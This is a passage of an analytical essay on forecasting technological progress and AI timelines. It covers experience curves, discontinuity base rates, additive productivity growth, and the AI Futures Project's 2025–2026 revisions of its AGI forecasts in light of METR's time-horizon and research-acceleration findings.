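In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise for 51 products, forecasting cost from cumulative production instead of time. They used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It forecast costs about as well as a time trend, because production of most products had grown at a fairly steady exponential rate.

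The two rules disagree when production slows. If cumulative production starts growing half as fast, Wright's law predicts that costs will also fall half as fast. A slow spell therefore delays the median date but isn't evidence against the curve. Slow growth likewise delays a regime switch that forecasters measure in doublings of output. Neither rule makes a jump more likely. However, Lafond and colleagues used actual later production figures in their forecasts, and a real forecaster would have to predict those too.

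Progress can also slow because one part of a technology has stopped improving. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found that wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen. If turbines and other costs each start at half the total, the total falls by 2% in the first year but by only about 1% a year after 25 years, even without bad luck. They forecast that the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar power has no such floor in their forecast, because panels and installation have both become about 12% cheaper a year.

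For wind, a forecaster who averaged the whole record would be too optimistic. Baumgärtner and Farmer got statistically equivalent results when they left out the latest data, which is some protection against an explanation invented after the fact. They also report that later renewable costs have so far typically fallen within the 95% error bands from Farmer and Lafond's method.

### How often technologies jump

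A forecaster who wants to add jumps to such a model needs a base rate for them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. In its example, a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, which is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity.

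By this definition, slow progress makes later jumps look larger. If the record had been rising by only 1 unit a year, the same new record would be a 195-year discontinuity. Slow years can therefore make a large discontinuity more likely, even if no gain in the record itself has become more likely.

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a discontinuity large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

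| | At least 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust cases. These cases occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which would give any given trend a 7% chance of one between now and 2100.

That rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says they started from a suggested breakthrough and then searched for data on related measures. They describe the result as a loose upper bound, although they may have missed jumps in trends they followed only briefly.

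Informal lists are even less reliable. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimates a base rate of 32% for discontinuities from a broad list of technologies. AI Impacts replied that its own data had confirmed only three of the seven apparent big discontinuities that both projects had examined. Broad categories such as robotics also contain many technologies, so a jump somewhere in the category is weak evidence about the chance of a jump in any one of them.

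How often discontinuities appear also depends on what is measured. Discontinuities of at least ten years appeared in 13 of the 16 trends for product features, such as the height of buildings, and in 4 of the 8 for technical features, such as light intensity. They appeared in only 2 of the 6 trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, and in 1 of the remaining 8, a mixed group that includes measures of value and of whole industries. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight, but not clearly one in energy per dollar. GWP measures value, so a base rate drawn from ship sizes and building heights is probably too high for it.

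The number of jumps in a technology's history depends on the trend it is compared with. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities of more than ten years compared with linear or exponential trends, but none compared with a hyperbola. A forecaster who replaces a hyperbolic trend with an exponential one will therefore find more jumps in the same history. The extra jumps are a reason to include jumps in the new model, but they don't show whether jumps are becoming more frequent.

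Most of these cases were also single leaps, whereas explosive growth requires a lasting change of rate. A few did bring a lasting change. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material was found in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

### Whether a long wait makes an advance more likely

The most direct evidence on overdue advances comes from record-breaking performances. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one tended to take.

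In the model they built to explain this, the chance of waiting at least w more attempts after Q attempts without a record is roughly

Q ÷ (Q + w)

so the median further wait is as long as the wait so far. After 100 fruitless attempts it is another 100, and after 200 it is another 200. The formula holds when the further wait is short compared with the total number of attempts.

Differences in task difficulty could explain some of this pattern. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard a task is should still lower their estimate of the hazard as the wait goes on, as with the coin of unknown bias. But Yin and Wang counted attempts rather than years, and they counted every new record, however small. If people try more often, the calendar wait can shorten even as each attempt becomes less likely to succeed.

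In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked 204 capabilities of electronic components, such as memory speed, by calendar year. They counted an advance when the best products improved by more than about 26% between observations. Progress was uneven, and in the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 78% of the bursts of progress lasted only one observed year.

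The odds of an advance fell by about 9% for each extra year of waiting. This decline was barely statistically significant in one test and not significant in another that allowed for slow changes in the overall rate of advances. The data therefore provide no evidence that a longer wait makes an advance more likely, and only weak evidence that it makes one less likely.

Forecasts of the advances based on each capability's history, including the time since its last advance, had a Brier score of 0.0980 (a measure of squared error where lower is better). Giving every capability a 10.9% chance, the overall frequency of advances, would have scored 0.0975, although nobody knew that exact frequency in advance. Adding twenty facts about products and manufacturers worsened the score to 0.1048. When this larger model gave chances of 30–40%, advances happened only 10% of the time.

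### Productivity that grows by equal steps

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as slow. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grows exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue that economists have expected too much TFP growth. They find that TFP has grown by roughly equal amounts each year, which makes its percentage growth fall.

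US productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. This constant increase amounted to 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60. On this view, forecasters should have expected the productivity slowdown.

Jones and colleagues compared the two models on US data from 1890 to 2022. For each year, they used the data up to that point to estimate the current yearly step or percentage rate, then calculated each model's probability distribution for productivity ten years later. They took the logarithm of each model's probability density at the actual result and summed these scores over the years. The difference between the totals is the log Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other.

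In ordinary Bayesian updating, a log Bayes factor of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. Jones and colleagues considered this too confident, because neither model is exactly true and noisy data can easily produce a difference of that size. They therefore multiplied the log Bayes factor by a quarter before updating, so that it multiplies the odds by only about 2. A log Bayes factor of 3 then raises their starting probability for the additive model from 10% to 19%, instead of 69%.

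Even with this handicap, the additive model's probability ended close to 100%. Its mean squared error ten years ahead was 57% lower than the exponential model's. In the paper's table, it also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries, all except Greece, although the text gives the exception as Ireland.

Jones and colleagues did not test a hyperbolic curve, which assumes that growth accelerates, but it bends upwards more than an exponential and so would presumably have done even worse for productivity since the war. Additive growth corresponds to a B of −1 in the hyperbolic rule, so 1/g rises by 1 every year. Growth of 1% then falls to 0.8% after 25 years. Under additive growth, productivity growth never reaches 30%, so a forecast that depends on reaching 30% has no median date unless the yearly additions change in size.

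The estimated US step has changed before, rising from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950 (with productivity in 1890 set to 1). Neither model predicted this. The evidence for exponential growth was strongest around 1950, just after the increase, when a forecaster would have been most tempted to assume that growth would keep accelerating.

Jones and colleagues also cite evidence that productivity at the technological frontier grew by roughly equal steps within each of three periods, 1650 to 1830, 1830 to 1930, and since 1930. Two changes in step size in about 375 years suggest roughly a 0.5% chance of another each year, or a one-in-three chance by 2100. But a repeat of the 1930s change, when the step size grew 3.5-fold, would raise productivity growth only from about 1% to 3.5%. GWP also depends on population and capital, so it need not grow additively even if productivity does.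 The finding supports a later median date and a model with regime switches, but it does not imply that slow years bring the next switch closer.

### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated acceleration. In January 2001, when US growth had recently exceeded 5%, he wrote that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that its long-term growth would be "double exponential", meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He also expected recessions to be short and shallow.

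According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), US growth from 2002 to 2024 exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and during the pandemic recovery in 2021. The recession that began in the late 2000s was the deepest since the Great Depression.

In 2024, Kurzweil acknowledged that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He mostly blamed the statistics, which leave out much of the value of free digital products, and he kept roughly his original date for human-level AI. He may be partly right about the statistics. But if they explain the shortfall, low GDP growth is no longer evidence against his forecast, and the forecast no longer implies that GDP will accelerate.

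The failure of his forecast is strong evidence against his assumption that better computing would quickly raise measured growth, but much weaker evidence about when AI will match people. This was one person's forecast for one country, so it cannot show how often such extrapolations fail. Von Foerster's population curve failed similarly, after a period of unusually fast growth.

### A test of the jump revision

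Forecasters have tested how to estimate drift, how wide to make the error bands and which trend to extend. None of the tests above compares forecasters who raise the chance of a large jump after slow years with forecasters who keep it the same. A backtest could make that comparison in five steps.

1. Choose technologies by a fixed rule, such as every product with at least 30 years of data, and include those that stopped improving.
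2. Define a slow spell in advance, for example five years at less than half the earlier average rate. Measure jumps against that earlier rate too, so that the slow spell does not make them look larger.
3. At each date, use only the data available then to make three forecasts. All three start from a random walk with drift and add a hazard of a jump. One keeps the hazard constant, one raises it after a slow spell, and one lowers it.
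4. Score the forecasts separately on when the technology reaches a threshold and on whether a jump happens within ten years. A forecaster could do well on the date and badly on the jump.
5. Judge the differences by resampling whole technologies and blocks of years, because overlapping forecasts share the same shocks.

Large jumps are so rare that testing whether they are more common after slow spells would take a lot of data. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of a large jump in a normal year and a 0.2% chance in a year that follows a slow spell, and half of all years follow one. A study would need about 70 jumps to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take roughly 45,000 years of data summed across technologies, such as 1,000 technologies followed for 45 years each. At these rates, Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies would probably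 include one or two large jumps, and most AI benchmarks have existed for only a few years.

Smaller advances are already common enough to test forecasts against. M'Hamdi and Jeong's data contain 270 in 2,449 yearly observations. A forecaster who raised the odds of an advance after each quiet year would, if anything, have moved them in the wrong direction.

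## How AI timeline forecasts were revised in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of when AI will match people are too recent for a backtest of this kind, but some forecasters have published their numbers and reasons each time they changed their minds. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, has published the fullest record. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after breaking with OpenAI in 2024. He forecasts with Eli Lifland, who ranks first in a RAND forecasting programme according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

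In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Both forecasters moved their median dates later over the next nine months, then earlier again in 2026. The table gives their medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the figures come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years that the project reported in April 2026.

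| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

### From time horizons to dates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A stricter version requires an 80% success rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends the trend in time horizons until they are long enough for an automated coder, meaning AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff.

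The table shows a simplified version of this step. It assumes that AI now has an 80% time horizon of one hour and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time now | Horizon required | Wait if doubling time stays constant | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | 69 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 3 working years | 50 months | 29 months |
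| 4 months | 1 working year | 44 months | 27 months |

The last column assumes superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches infinity after 40 months. The required horizon then matters little, because the last doublings are so quick. Lowering it from three years to one moves the forecast only two months earlier, compared with six when the doubling time is constant.

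The project prefers a superexponential trend because it expects AI to outperform people eventually on tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't determine how soon or how sharply. When Kokotajlo switched to an exponential trend in December 2025 and kept his other settings, the forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. But an exponential trend with the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, gave 2030.

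AI's own contribution to research is a second source of acceleration. The model ties time horizons to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rather than to calendar time. If AI speeds up research, effective compute grows faster and AI reaches the required time horizon sooner. Slower growth in chips, investment or staff delays this.

Once AI has automated coding, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers obsolete, and the last is superintelligence. Forecasters call the period from automated coding to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff is the closest thing in these forecasts to a regime switch, although it is a change in AI capabilities, not GWP.

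The speed of the takeoff depends largely on a ratio, b. It is the time AI needs to double its speed-up of research divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming only research taste improves. If b is 0.7, five doublings take 2.8 times as long as the first, and infinitely many would take only 3.3 times as long. If b is 1.2, five doublings take 7.4 times as long as the first, and progress slows unless more computing power or better coding makes up the difference.

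### A five-year delay that came mostly from corrections

The April 2025 model, with median settings and a superexponential trend, predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder) in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down this five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Reason | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it has fully automated coding | 2 years |
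| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other settings, mainly the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the total delay, or about an eighth, came from observed progress, with time horizons growing more slowly than the project had expected. This is part of the last row. Even that figure used only 80% horizons and left out a new model's strong result at 50%, that of Claude Opus 4.5. Another part of the delay came from a new projection of slower growth in computing power and staff, and most of the rest came from corrections to the forecasting model.

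The largest correction concerned diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But if ideas get harder to find, as in semi-endogenous growth models, that gain fades. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before full automation, partly because of a bug.

Newspapers made the delay look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the project had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. In a January clarification, the project objected that such reports compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median, which falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long late tail. The project had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Since April 2025,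 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

Their stated reasons also mostly concern modelling. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, then to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo said in November that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. In December he wrote that he still intuitively leaned towards an automated coder arriving within five years, but was mostly deferring to the model.

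### A later date and a slower takeoff

The model's chance of a fast takeoff fell when the median moved later. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median, which by definition had a 50% chance in the old model. The median value of b rose from about 0.7 to 1.2, so the median takeoff no longer accelerates on research taste alone. This change also came from correcting the model, as the project had replaced a rough guess about diminishing returns with estimates of how quickly AI moves through the range of human ability.

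Slow progress would further reduce the chance of a fast takeoff, because the model links early dates to fast takeoffs. In 17% of simulations, b is lower than the old model's median, but the share is 35% among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the forecaster has to discard the simulations that reached one by then. Assuming those are 10% of the total, the share with such a low b falls from 17% to 15%.

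The forecasters then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland set his median for an automated coder at mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the model's, because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. (The January clarification still reported an adjustment of that size.) But he raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

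Lifland's forecast therefore had a later date and a faster takeoff than the model, which looks like the pair of changes that slow growth sometimes prompts. But he had a separate reason for each change, and neither reason for the faster takeoff depended on recent progress having been slow. (The second was that AI companies with plenty of AI labour could choose research that needs less computing power.)

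Kokotajlo suggested that delay could itself make the takeoff faster. If AI arrives later, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. He offered this tentatively, as a reason to doubt the model's link between early dates and fast takeoffs, and did not quantify the effect. The argument works if companies keep buying chips while waiting for better algorithms. If progress is slow because chips or investment are scarce, there will be less computing power to exploit.

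In his forecast of dates, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened both tails. He gave about a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He widened the early tail because of his intuition and some private information, and the late tail because he was cautious about the model. Heavy-tailed shocks also widen both tails, but Kokotajlo had a different argument for each.

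### Two thirds of the predicted pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, takeoff would start at the end of 2027, 32 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21. It would last about a year and a half instead of one year, ending in mid-2029.

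Slowing the whole scenario by a constant factor delays the takeoff and makes it more gradual. The revised forecast allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and puts the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on which measures are counted and how they are combined. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the 85% predicted in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%.

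One of the apparent shortfalls was partly due to an incorrectly drawn graph. Time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, but that curve didn't match the model behind it. Compared with a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, they were growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace, slightly ahead of schedule. A forecaster who looked only at the published graph would have counted this as slow progress and revised the date unnecessarily.

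The newsletter Second Thoughts argued the opposite, that 65% was too generous. The project itself estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what it had predicted, and the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The criticism was fair because the whole scenario depends on that speed-up. However, much of the gap arose because the project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, so it was again partly a correction rather than a slowdown.

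### The medians move back

The first reversal came within three months of the new model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Three newly tested AI models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. METR had also released a new version of its test, which showed faster growth than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

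Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the earlier table of waits, with a constant doubling time, the faster trend shortens the wait by 19 months and the lower requirement by another 6. Most of this revision therefore reflected better performance, although some of the faster trend came from measuring the same models differently.

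The 0.6-year delay that the project had attributed to slow growth in time horizons had now been more than reversed. As the forecast date moved earlier, Kokotajlo also made small changes that slightly sped up his predicted takeoff.

The AI Futures Project's August update, *Uplift and Revenue*, kept the project's dates almost the same but no longer relied only on time horizons. It also used revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

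The required uplift is easier to judge than the required time horizon, so this change removed much of the argument over whether time horizons are superexponential. The August model also added the time companies need to train a new AI model before they can benefit from better software. That lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff, even though the forecast dates became slightly earlier. The project also decided that its forecasts would assume no deliberate slowdown, a kind of change that can move a published median without new evidence about the technology.

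By then, estimated progress had risen from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's three methods gave almost the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. Within three months, all three dates looked too late.

### METR's findings in November 2026

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. They found that extra computing power did not explain the speed-up.

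*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In August, the estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the project's most aggressive.

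All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland's median estimate had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They reached these figures after trying several methods.

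| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much Anthropic automates each research task | late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra research speed each capability gain brings | July to December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

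These results are less independent than the number of rows suggests, because most of the methods rely on data about the same company. The last method, the simplest form of Bayesian updating, discards every simulation that disagrees with the observation. Very few simulations remain, and they are the model's most extreme ones. If the model was wrong, they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts for 2027 may be unreliable. An investigation into the cause of the model's error was inconclusive.

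Filtering on 1.7 also treats a rough estimate as exact. If the prior is 4%, and METR was ten times as likely to report such a speed-up when it was real as when the true figure was lower, the probability that it is real rises to 29%. A forecaster who ends up well above that needs stronger evidence or a reason to think that 4% was too low. One such reason is that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that forecasters who made large changes in November should have made many of them earlier.

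Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said some evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but also called for far more and better evidence.

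In November 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts to later dates, although Anthropic's rate of improvement seems to have doubled around October. They could hardly have known this, because the evidence includes scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Their revision still shows how a forecaster can react to a slow period after it has ended.

The largest of the December corrections fixed the treatment of diminishing returns, which lowered the estimated effect of AI on research before full automation. The fix was right regardless of later events, but it made the forecast less accurate. By November the project judged that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. Other mistakes in the old model had presumably offset the one that was corrected.

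METR's second report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models' time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would grow to a working year by about autumn 2028. An 80% horizon, which Kokotajlo used for his requirement, would reach that length later.

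In January, the project had assumed 5.5 months per doubling. At that rate, the eleven doublings from one hour to a working year would take 60 months, compared with 39 at the new rate. A forecaster who switched from the old rate to the new one would have had to bring the date forward by almost two years, even without assuming a superexponential curve.

### What time horizons measure

The strongest disagreement is about whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they don't, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

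Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds shorter horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, but only by a factor of two or three, with no sign that the gap is growing quickly. If horizons on real tasks stay three times shorter, the required horizon arrives 1.6 doublings later, or about six months at METR's rate. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, real horizons are doubling more slowly and the delay could be many years. A few months of data from one company is not enough to tell which is right, and METR's study of Anthropic measured the rate of progress in a different way.

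The Redwood forecaster had underestimated AI's ability on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. AI's time horizon on these tasks turned out to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when the forecaster had expected about 4 times. The difference equals 2.3 doublings, or eight months of progress at METR's latest rate. In 2026, the forecaster revised the forecast towards faster progress, partly because AI seemed further along and partly because it was proving useful at a lower level of ability than expected.

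An earlier Redwood post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly refuted by mid-2027. But it also predicted that AI would about double the speed of research engineering inside the leading AI companies by early 2027. A forecaster can therefore reject the earliest dates and still predict a large acceleration. Neither position depends on a slow period making a jump more likely.

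Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the November revisions but not their full size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reasons that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot. For the same reasons, a forecast brought forward by two years based on one report could later move back again.

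Forecasters as a group had more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's own forecasts had also underestimated progress. These results cover only one unusually fast period, so they don't show that future forecasts will miss in the same direction.

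### A late median with a heavy early tail

Ege Erdil's calculation from past growth regimes gave a median wait of about 11 doublings, but his forecast based on AI is now much earlier. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median year for full automation was 2040.

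These numbers are for two different events, but they can be combined if an explosion would soon lead to full automation. With a constant hazard and a median of 2040, the chance of the event before 2029 would be about 10%, half of Erdil's 20%. His forecast implies a hazard of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year afterwards, assuming it is constant from then on. An explosion before 2029 is a serious possibility, but if it doesn't happen by then, it could take many more years.

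Under this forecast, slow years don't make a jump more likely. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, Erdil would have to remove the 20% and rescale the rest. With a constant hazard of 4%, his median would move from 2040 to about 2045, and the chance of an explosion in the following year would be less than half what it is now.

Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagrees with Lifland partly about what counts as evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that forecasters can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to the automation of real work. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. Someone who discounts benchmarks this way should revise their median less than Lifland does, whether time horizons start doubling faster or stall.

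The next two years will test these forecasts against each other. If another forecaster gives an explosion an 80% chance before 2029 and none happens, that outcome was four times as likely under Erdil's forecast as under the other one. Someone who began with even odds between the two should then be 80% confident in Erdil's. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do, two years without an explosion would be much weaker evidence against the project's dates.
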